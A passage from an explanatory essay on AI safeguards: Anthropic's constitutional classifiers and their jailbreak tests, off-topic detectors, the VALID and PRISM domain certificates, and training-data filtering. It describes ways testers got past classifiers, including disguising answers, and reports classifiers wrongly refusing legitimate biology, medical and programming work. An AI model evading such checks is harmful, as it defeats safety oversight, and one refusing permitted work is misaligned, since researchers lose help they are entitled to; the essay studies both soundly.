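L_t is high when the estimate after token t is far from the correct verdict on the complete answer, and the sum runs over all tokens. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. Including L_text helps keep the classifier from fitting its examples too closely.

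A user may read harmful information before the software stops an answer. In an automated test with 10,000 attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of attempts it stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

### Why a separate check is harder to persuade

A user who convinces Claude that a forbidden request is legitimate must still get past the classifier, which only produces a score and never replies to the user. A workaround therefore has to get an answer from Claude and keep the text from looking forbidden. The answer must also be good enough to use, and disguising the text can make it less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the second Anthropic study, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions. It got 74.2% right normally, but only 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of disguise. The researchers are not reassured,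 because the gap between the two disguises suggests that somebody could find one that reduces accuracy even less.

The first study measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from human testers. With only Claude's own safety training, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding a classifier that checked requests cut this to 2%, and adding a second that checked answers cut it to 0.5%.

A classifier is itself a language model, however, so unfamiliar text can still fool it.

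### The first version

In one of two tests of their classifiers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal* workaround, meaning one that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part. The researchers estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why they wrote "over 3,000" hours in the study's summary.

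Testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even when an answer counted with only half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. When an answer needed about the same detail to count, no report contained more than five.

In the automated test, the researchers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, using attacks that included techniques absent from the classifiers' training. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and required 23.7% more computation.

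These results come from different systems. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points covered chemical weapons alone and had faced only automated attacks. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of subjects, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 2025 study therefore showed that classifiers could be very robust or fairly unobtrusive, but it didn't show both in one system under human attack.

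### The second version

In the first version, each classifier checked only half of the exchange, so the pair could miss an answer that looks harmless on its own but is harmful as a reply to a particular request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

To save computing, they run a lightweight check before the more demanding one. The first check is a linear probe, a simpler kind of probe than the ones Yunis and colleagues used for scoping. It takes the activations that Claude already produces while writing, multiplies each by a trained weight and adds up the results. The researchers estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs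 about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe has to judge unfinished answers, and a harmful answer can begin with the same sentences as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on those sentences, although nothing in them is harmful yet. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word couldn't trigger it, and gave each position t in the answer a weight in the training loss of

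w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the averaged score at position t, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores. The researchers set τ to 1, so a position with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. As a result, the probe learns mainly from the passages it scores as most suspicious.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score combines both opinions:

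z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. But it is less independent of the model than a fully separate check, since the probe reads one particular model's activations and a new model would need a new probe.

The researchers ran the complete system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system's verdicts are recorded but don't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. The table compares it with the earlier designs, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 one. A workaround counts as serious if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five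 of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Serious workarounds found | Per million attempts | Traffic refused | Added computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

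The drop in added computation is the most convincing result. If the first design added about 24% to Claude's computation, 3.5% of that is a little under 1%, which fits the figure of about 1% in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

The study compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the drop must therefore have come from something other than the new architecture, such as different thresholds or training data. The final system even refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

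The robustness figures rest on very few events, 1 in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and 13 in about 695,000 on the rebuilt old one. If the two were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the new system would still occur about 15% of the time. The tests also used different Claude models and some different questions. The new system is probably more robust, but these numbers don't establish by how much. Outside testers have still found ways through, including universal ones against an intermediate version of the new system, though these took substantial effort.

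### A million conversations a day

Even a refusal rate of a fraction of a percent affects many people on a popular chatbot. The table applies each published rate to a service with a million conversations a day.

| System | Refused | Refusals per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | about 44% | 440,000 |
| 2025 improved method, wider set of subjects | 1.74% | 17,400 |
| 2025 improved method, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points added | 3,800 |
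| 2026 rebuild of the first design | 0.073% | 730 |
| 2026 final system | 0.050% | 500 |

Some of these refusals are correct, but very few people ask a chatbot for help with weapons, so most are probably false. The 3,800 is uncertain because it comes from about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000. The last two rates are per query, and a conversation can contain many queries. With ten queries per conversation, a rate of 0.05% could mean up to 5,000 interrupted conversations a day, though probably fewer, because the same conversations tend to set off the classifier repeatedly.

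The average also doesn't show which users get refused. Suppose 1% of the million conversations concern biology or chemistry, and all 500 refusals fall among them. A scientist asking about those subjects would have one conversation in 20 refused, while a customer planning a holiday would have none refused.

### Detecting off-topic requests

Businesses can use the same technique to keep an assistant on its subject. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a detector developed at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. One of its examples is a health policy chatbot that writes Python on request, much like the car dealer's bot.

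Their detector reads two texts, the system prompt S and the user's request U, and calculates

F(S, U) = 1 if U is off-topic for S, and 0 otherwise

The domain is part of the classifier's input, so a deployer can change the domain by editing the system prompt, without training a new classifier. An agency needs the classifier before it has users whose requests could serve as examples, so the team had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and requests, half of them off-topic. The team used a small part of these for training and testing.

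The table shows results on 17,201 pairs that were not in the detectors' training data. Precision is the share of rejected requests that were off-topic, and recall is the share of off-topic requests that the method rejected.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that reads both texts together | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detector that encodes each text separately | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to refuse | 0.94 | 0.97 |
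| GPT-4o mini with instructions to refuse | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Assuming half of the test requests were off-topic, the best detector wrongly rejected about 1% of legitimate requests, and GPT-4o about 6%. At those rates, if a bank's assistant received 990 legitimate requests and ten off-topic ones, the detector would wrongly reject about ten requests and GPT-4o about 61. The detector takes around 0.03 seconds per check on a modest graphics processor.

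Real users' requests may be harder to classify, since GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test requests. Chua and colleagues also tested the detectors on harmful requests from three outside collections, pairing each request with a randomly chosen system prompt. The detector that had done best on the artificial data caught 74% to 83% of them, while the other caught 86% to 99%. Results on harmful requests are weak evidence of how well the detectors catch ordinary off-topic questions, and the training data was mainly in English.

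*Fence* (2026) describes a similar off-topic check that covers the answer as well as the request. It trains small guard models on artificial data for one use, and these models did better than simple prompts to a language model. Like trained refusals, a separate detector probably helps most when the assistant runs on a smaller model.

This kind of detector is useless if nobody can define the domain. Chua and colleagues point out that "off-topic" means almost nothing when the system prompt is something like "Chat about anything". A classifier for forbidden subjects also needs a definition of those subjects, and it makes its worst mistakes where that definition is hardest to write.

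### Work close to the forbidden subject

Rules against chemical weapons are comparatively easy to write because they can refer to the lists of chemicals in an international treaty. Even so, the 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, the exam collection that OffTopicEval also used, and 26% of those from a graduate-level set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem was the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

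Better understanding won't remove all of it, because some legitimate work resembles forbidden work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. People with bad intentions can also present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

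Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows the drawbacks of this approach. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology blocked because it judged that the model could give substantial help to somebody developing a biological weapon. The classifiers sent flagged requests to a less capable Claude model, which is gentler than a refusal, but users could miss the switch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

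Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes a request that had little to do with biological danger. Patro maintains a program that analyses RNA sequencing data and wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. Fable 5 immediately flagged the detailed plan for the rewrite and offered to pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier presumably reacted to the biological vocabulary, since the task was programming.

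Tests in July found the same pattern in medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals of medical exam questions on anatomy and physiology, and of routine cases of inherited metabolic disease. The refusal rates were well above the average Anthropic had reported, which was under 5% of sessions. The researchers could not tell from outside whether the biology classifier caused the refusals.

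*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that, in most set-ups, providers' filters blocked more requests than the models themselves refused. When testers made requests openly, the systems refused legitimate research more often than threats the researchers had constructed. A classifier that reacts to vocabulary would behave this way, since real research can contain more alarming words than a carefully written threat.

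Weidener (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found that the odds of refusal for biological research prompts were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through others, though the most cautious interval runs from about 6 to 78. Of Anthropic's strict refusals, 99.8% carried the same safety code, which suggests a filter and not a case-by-case decision by the model. Weidener also scored how well models told risky prompts from legitimate ones, using Youden's J:

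J = share of risky prompts refused − share of legitimate prompts refused

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests. A stricter filter can therefore block more legitimate biology requests without improving safety.

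Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's classifier, described the harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. In August it announced that its own tests had shown about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. A more careful definition of the category would evidently have prevented most of the original false alarms. The classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, including some that are very probably harmless, which Anthropic keeps as a safety margin. Anthropic may have lost customers because of the delay. The founder of a company that routes users' requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

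In the remaining cases, the text of a request may not show whether the user intends harm. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send the same words, so a more accurate classifier could not tell them apart. AI companies have begun to check the person instead. According to a report on its safeguards, Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers after checking their organisation and its information security. It also now runs a verification programme for life scientists. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and offers vetted institutions a less restricted service. That programme is open only to selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement, so biologists elsewhere still have to get past the classifier.

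## A mathematical bound on out-of-domain answers

People spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, but testing can't rule out a workaround that nobody has tried yet. Mathematical guarantees for such filters have a similar gap. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds a safety classifier's average error rate, but only as long as users' prompts follow the same distribution as the test sample. That condition fails when someone deliberately picks unusual prompts to find a workaround.

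In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee they call *domain certification*. They calculate an upper limit on the probability that a system gives a particular unwanted answer, whatever the user types, rather than counting how many known workarounds succeed.

### What the certificate covers

Their example is a health service's chatbot that somebody wants to use for help with tax fraud. They divide all possible answers into three sets. The target domain contains answers about health. The forbidden set F contains the off-domain answers the deployer wants to prevent, such as advice on tax fraud. The third set contains text nobody would bother to ask for, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times.

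To decide whether an answer belongs in F, a deployer can ask whether anyone would try to get it and whether it could do harm. A love poem harms nobody, but people may well ask for one, so a deployer that doesn't want to pay for generating poems can include them in F.

The certificate for a single answer y is a number ε_y such that

L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x

Here L(y|x) is the probability that the model L gives exactly the answer y to the prompt x. The certificate for a set of answers is a number ε that works for all of them:

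L(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every answer y in F

ε is the highest limit for any single answer in the set. For an ordinary language model, the only bound anyone can certify is a useless ε = 1, because for almost any sentence, some prompt might make the model nearly certain to produce it.

### How VALID works

Emde and colleagues obtain better certificates with an algorithm called VALID ("Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal"), which combines two language models. L is a capable general model that answers the user. G, the guide, is a much smaller model that the researchers train from scratch on text from the intended domain only, such as medical writing. G does not receive the prompt. It calculates only how probable an answer's text is, based on this training.

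For each request, the system goes through these steps:

1. L reads the prompt x and proposes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The software calculates log2(L(y|x) / G(y)), which measures how much more probable the answer is under L than under G.
3. If the result is at most k × N, the user gets the answer. The deployer chooses k, which is a limit in bits per token.
4. Otherwise the software discards the answer and L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system abstains.

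One bit is a factor of two, so with k = 2, L can give each token, on average, up to four times the probability that G gives it.

The bound follows from step 3. In a single attempt, the probability that the user gets the answer y is zero if the rule rejects y, and L(y|x) if the rule accepts it. But the rule accepts y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the probability can't exceed that number in either case. Over T attempts it can't exceed T times as much. If M is the whole system, then

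M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The prompt x appears only on the left side of the inequality. By rewording a request, a user can change how likely L is to propose a given answer, but not G(y), because G doesn't take the request as input. If a prompt makes L too likely to give a forbidden answer, the ratio in step 2 exceeds the limit and the software discards the answer. To get that answer past the check, a user has to find a prompt under which L is unlikely to give it, so most attempts will fail. Finding the best such prompt would be difficult without access to G, and even that prompt can't raise the probability of the answer above the bound.

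This puts VALID between an output limit and an architectural boundary. Some inputs may still produce a forbidden answer, but the designer can show from the system's construction how unlikely each such answer is.

The idea comes from copyright research. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) limited the probability that a model copies a work by comparing the model with a "safe" one trained without that work. Their safe model reads the prompt, so if a user pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, the safe model copies it too, and the limit no longer restricts anything. They consider this reasonable because the user supplied the poem. A health chatbot's provider doesn't want users to be able to loosen the limit this way, and hiding the prompt from G prevents it.

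### A worked example

Suppose L proposes two answers of ten tokens each and gives every token a probability of 0.1. The deployer has set k = 2 and T = 1. G gives each token a probability of 0.05 in the in-domain answer and 0.01 in the off-domain one.

| | In-domain answer | Off-domain answer |
|---|---|---|
| L's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| G's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio per token | 2 (1 bit) | 10 (3.32 bits) |
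| Decision | Released | Rejected |
| Probability under L alone, for this prompt | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Upper limit under VALID, for any prompt | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

The limit for the off-domain answer is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹⁴. That is 10,000 times lower than the answer's probability under L alone, and even this understates the difference, because the limit applies to all prompts, while L's 10⁻¹⁰ applies to one prompt and could be far higher for another. To get the answer released at all, a user would need a prompt under which L gave its tokens an average probability of 0.04 or less, since 0.04¹⁰ is about 10⁻¹⁴.

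The in-domain answer's limit is higher than its probability, so it doesn't get in the way.

The limit has to grow with the length of the answer because the ratio does. With a fixed limit of 20 bits, the system would refuse in-domain answers like this one if they had more than 20 tokens and release off-domain answers of up to six tokens.

Short answers remain a weak point even with a per-token limit. A two-token off-domain answer with the same probabilities as in the table has an upper limit of 0.0016.

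### The total probability of a forbidden answer

Emde and colleagues illustrate the choice of ε with a deployer that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. They recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. The deployer handles about 315 million requests a year, so one forbidden answer a year is a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per request. An ε of 10⁻⁹ would mean one forbidden answer roughly every three years.

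This calculation covers one forbidden answer. If the set contains 1,000 forbidden answers, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the deployer could see about 315 a year. There are far more than 1,000 ways to explain tax fraud, because every change of wording makes a new answer.

In the worked example, the certificate limits the probability of each off-domain answer to 0.04¹⁰, or 1 in 25¹⁰. If forbidden answers could have any of 25 words in each of their ten positions, there would be 25¹⁰ of them, and their total probability could reach 1 under the certificate. The system could then give a forbidden answer every time without exceeding the limit for any single one.

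In principle the limits can simply be added up, as Vyas and colleagues do for copyright. For VALID, this gives an upper limit on the probability of getting *any* forbidden answer of N tokens:

2^(kN) × T × (G's total probability of writing such an answer)

With k = 2 and N = 100, the first factor is about 10⁶⁰. The result would be useful only if G's total probability of writing forbidden text of that length were below 10⁻⁶⁰, and nobody could check that. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable, so their certificate uses the worst single answer instead.

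Other researchers have bounded the total probability of unwanted answers, but only for one prompt at a time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats all possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the tree has more than 10⁵⁴ branches after ten tokens, so the method searches the parts most likely to contain harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The sum is a proven lower bound on the total. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates both a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the answer to a given prompt satisfies a rule. A deployer can use such methods to check known prompts, but the results don't cover the other prompts a persistent user will try.

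VALID's certificate also covers only one request at a time. The copyright method has the same limit, and *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy that method's definition and still let a user recover training text word for word over a series of prompts. The proof doesn't apply directly to VALID. But VALID's limits are much weaker for short answers, so it protects much less against a forbidden text given in small pieces than against the same text in one answer.

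### Tests on Shakespeare, computing news and medicine

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains. G had 34 million to 184 million parameters, while L had 2 billion or 8 billion.

| Domain | General model L | Guide G | Off-domain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on the plays | 33.7 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible and other texts |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on the news | 109.3 million parameters | The same texts, plus news on other subjects |
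| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million parameters | General-knowledge questions and answers |

With k set so that the system refused 10% of in-domain answers, 95% of the off-domain answers in each of the three domains had an upper limit on their probability below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, the limit for the median off-domain answer was about 10²⁴ times lower than the answer's probability under Llama alone with an ordinary prompt.

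These numbers describe only reference answers from existing datasets. The researchers also had Llama write its own answers to the off-domain questions. With the same 10% of false refusals, the median reduction was larger, about 10³³. But for at least a tenth of these answers, the limit was at least about 100 million times higher than the answer's ordinary probability. Such answers pass the rule in step 3, so the system would have released them in response to ordinary questions.

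This is consistent with the certificate because each of those answers was one of very many possible wordings, so its exact wording was extremely improbable in advance. But a user who asks the medical chatbot a geography question will accept any wording that is correct. For such a user, VALID is a filter that catches about 90% of off-domain answers, and the tiny probabilities add little protection.

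The researchers then chose ε first, as a deployer would, and lowered k until every off-domain answer in the sample met it. In the medical test, the system refused 15% of legitimate answers at an ε of 10⁻⁵. At that rate, a bank's assistant would turn away about 149 of 990 legitimate requests. The Singaporean off-topic detector would turn away about ten, though its rate comes from an easier test and it offers no guarantee. An ε of 10⁻⁵ is still 10,000 times weaker than the 10⁻⁹ in the researchers' own example.

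The researchers measured the loss of usefulness on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. An answer counted as correct only if Llama chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference explanation.

| Certificate | Score on PubMedQA |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| ε = 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| ε = 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

At a setting of 10⁻¹⁰, the system lost more than a third of its correct answers. In a summary on their website, *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025), the researchers write that the model "still has enough freedom" to answer medical questions correctly at this setting, but a hospital might find the loss too large.

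The loss was much larger on medical questions from MMLU, the exam collection. At ε = 1, a limit that any system satisfies even without VALID, the score was 37.1%, and at 10⁻¹⁰ it fell to 14.1%. With a looser threshold, the same system scored 65%. G had learned medicine from PubMedQA's research questions and evidently treated many exam questions as off-domain. A provider would have to train G on every style of question that users might ask, or the system would refuse questions that are well within the domain.

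Giving L five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false refusal rate for values of k above 2. It also makes the bound five times looser, which hardly matters at these scales. If rejections were purely random, five attempts would have removed almost all false refusals, so G probably rejects nearly every wording of the right answer to some questions.

G is too small to give good answers on its own, though using it alone would limit off-topic output, since a model trained only on medicine can't say much about tax fraud. In an artificial task of sorting short sequences, a small model trained only on the domain got 60% to 67% right, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model. VALID uses G only to recognise in-domain text, which is much easier than writing good answers.

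That also means the guide takes little computing power to train. The medical one took about two hours on eight high-end graphics processors. However, the software needs the exact probabilities that L gives to its tokens, which a company that rents a model over the internet may not be able to get. It also has to wait for the complete answer before showing any of it, so users can't read along while the model writes.

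### Which off-domain answers to check

The single-answer bound is a theorem, and anyone with G can calculate it for any text. The certificate for a whole domain is less reliable because nobody can list every off-domain answer. Emde and colleagues instead take the highest bound in a finite sample. An off-domain answer outside the sample could have a higher bound if G assigns its text a high probability.

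Their choice of sample probably helped. For the medical test, they removed off-domain answers that could also be medical, such as "10 million people every year", and focused on answers of at least ten tokens. They argue that this is realistic because modern chatbots are wordy, but the bound is weakest for short answers, and a user can ask a chatbot to be brief. In the news test, they replaced the highest probability with the 99.99th percentile because some of the highest-scoring texts were garbled, repetitive and meaningless. That is sensible, but the resulting worst-case figure excludes the top 0.01% of scores.

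With VALID, the deployer no longer has to worry about every prompt a user might invent, but it does have to worry about every off-domain answer that G might score like an in-domain one. This is probably a better position, because the deployer can search for such answers before releasing the product, and users can't see G's scores. But the search still relies on testing, so there is no proof that it has found them all.

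### Truth and context

G measures whether a text resembles its training data, so it can't be used to check whether a medical answer is true. A small model that has learned the style of medical writing assigns about the same probability to "This drug is safe during pregnancy" and "This drug is unsafe during pregnancy." An answer that gives the wrong dose also passes, because it is within the domain. Emde and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe VALID as "shushing" a model rather than aligning it.

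G also checks each answer without the question that prompted it. For example, a tax chatbot can properly answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. If someone asks how often to shower, the same answer is off-domain and terrible advice, but G still accepts it. The researchers suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, because an answer that mentioned showers would be improbable under a G trained only on tax text.

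A better guide might recognise more false statements. The guide's lack of context is harder to fix, because the proof depends on hiding the prompt from G. If G could read the prompt, users could also influence its score.

### A guide with a broader education

PRISM, the method in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), keeps VALID's rule and proof but replaces the guide. A model trained from scratch on a narrow set of texts has limited language ability, and many companies have less in-domain text than the 200,000 medical questions and answers that Emde and colleagues used. PRISM therefore starts with Llama 3.2 1B, which was already trained on a broad range of text.

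A guide like this needs further training, because it finds film reviews as natural as medical advice. Used as it was, it caught only about 20% of off-domain reference answers. The researchers therefore trained it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-domain ones, which came from general-knowledge questions, real ChatGPT conversations and artificial chats. They tried four ways of doing so. The simplest, PRISM-GA, minimises

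Loss = −(average of log G(y) over medical answers) + (average of log G(y) over off-domain answers)

The first term makes medical answers more probable under G, and the second makes off-domain answers less probable. A second version, PRISM-BC, turns G into a classifier that scores each answer on whether it belongs to the domain. The other two versions use preference training or a related method, which keeps the guide close to its starting point. They gave much weaker bounds, and Zhang's team suspects that this closeness prevented a sharp separation.

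The table compares the two best versions with the original VALID guide. The refusal rates are for answers that Llama 3 8B wrote itself. The last two columns show the PubMedQA score, which was 72.5% without any limit.

| Guide | Off-domain answers refused | Medical answers refused | Score at ε = 10⁻⁵ | Score at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | 90.5% | 9.4% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 97.6% | 3.1% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
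| PRISM-BC | 98.5% | 8.6% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

PRISM is clearly better, but the new guides had broader knowledge than VALID's guide and, unlike it, had seen off-domain examples. It is unclear how much each difference contributed to the improvement.

VALID's scores in the table differ surprisingly from the 66.7% and 47.7% that Emde and colleagues reported on the same benchmark, even though Zhang and colleagues used the guide that Emde's team had published. Zhang's team doesn't explain the gap. The most likely cause is a different sample of off-domain answers, since a single one to which G assigns a high probability forces the deployer to lower k for every request. In a test on real chatbot conversations, which none of the guides had been trained on, VALID had to refuse more than half of legitimate answers to reach any certificate below ε = 1. PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC reached one while refusing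 under 20%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried 100 maths problems disguised as medical stories, such as dosage calculations. VALID caught 86 of them but also refused 17% of medical answers. The researchers conclude that VALID was "easily tricked", citing its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.482. That score is low mainly because of the refused medical answers, since medical answers greatly outnumbered the maths problems in the test. PRISM-BC made no mistakes.

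The new guides were less reliable at detecting falsehoods. The researchers reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had a Llama model write convincing explanations for the wrong ones. They measured how often a guide rated a false answer as more suspicious than a true one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 80% for VALID, 84% for Llama 3.2 1B without further training, and 92% for PRISM-BC, which is still too low for a system that gives medical advice. Some of this accuracy may come from detecting differences in style, if the true explanations came from the original dataset and only the false ones from Llama.

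PRISM-BC's results also need some care because its guide is now a classifier instead of a language model. The proof still works for single answers, since it requires only that G's score not depend on the prompt. But a classifier's scores don't add up to 1 over all possible answers, as a language model's probabilities do, so PRISM-BC loses even a theoretical way to bound the total probability of off-domain answers. It is close to an ordinary guard classifier with VALID's rule added, and its certificate for a new kind of off-domain answer is only as reliable as the classifier's judgement of that answer.

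PRISM's guides don't see the prompt either, so a tax chatbot that used one could still tell somebody to shower once a year.

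## Models trained without the knowledge of a domain

VALID's medical guide can't produce much about tax fraud because its developers trained it only on medical text. The developer of a large model can create a similar gap by removing one subject from the training text. If this works, the model lacks the knowledge of that subject that a model trained to refuse would still contain.

Filtering training data works much better for excluding one subject from a model than for limiting a tool to a single subject, because even a car dealer's bot needs the general ability that comes from text on every subject. Developers therefore use filtering to keep a small area of knowledge, usually a dangerous one, out of an otherwise general model. They have to do this during training, so a business that rents or downloads a finished model can't use the method.

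### How a filter chooses what to drop

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed biology related to biological weapons from the training data of several language models. They worked with a harmless stand-in, the subjects covered by a public multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio. Their filter works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted subject. After removing terms that are also common in general biology, the researchers had a list of 6,178.
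2. Software searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data, which settles the matter for about 92% of documents.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to be about the unwanted subject.
4. The software drops every document whose score exceeds a threshold. Other text makes up the lost volume, so that the filtered model trains on as many tokens as an unfiltered one.

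The keyword search is so cheap that the whole filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

It is also imprecise. On a test set where more than a third of the documents were on the unwanted subject, it caught 98% of those documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. The share of correct flags must be lower on ordinary web text, which contains far less of the subject.

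The classifier in step 3 should correct such mistakes, but O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. They removed a document if the classifier gave it more than about a 1% chance of being about the unwanted subject. The documents that failed both checks included an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news item on oil prices and the Omicron variant, and a programmers' discussion of tools for protecting code from copying.

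### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, 500 billion in the main stage and 50 billion in a final stage with more scientific and instructional text. In the main stage, both the strong and weak filters dropped every document that the keyword search flagged, about 35 million of 410 million. In the final stage, the strong filter did the same, while the weak filter also used the classifier.

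The table compares the two filtered models with an unfiltered one. Guessing would score 25% on either biology test.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, final stage | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Removed biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Removed biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
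| General exam questions (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

In the test with hidden options, the model sees only the question, and its answer is whichever of the four options it assigns the highest probability. Filtering reduced accuracy on this test to about the level of guessing. On the ordinary multiple-choice test, it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

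Some of the remaining advantage probably comes from good guessing. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio test. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, but the rest may still contain subtler clues.

The general scores barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is not evidence that filtering improves models.

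The models' gap in biology knowledge persisted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. That is more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood, but the researchers acknowledge that it isn't much in absolute terms, and it is about 1/1,800 of the text each model originally learned from.

Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the missing biology knowledge either. The same training quickly undid circuit breakers, the method that scrambles a model's internal representation of forbidden requests. Companies that fine-tune a model on their own documents could therefore accidentally remove such a safeguard.

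These results come from fairly weak models. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model got about half of the original biology test right, and they never trained any of the models to hold a conversation. They also had an unusually clear idea of what to filter, because the filter's keywords came from a collection that included papers the test's creators had used to write their questions. A developer without such a collection would probably filter less accurately.

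The researchers also tried adding deliberately false documents about the removed biology to make the subject harder to learn later. This didn't help much and often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the documents taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

### When the answer is in the prompt

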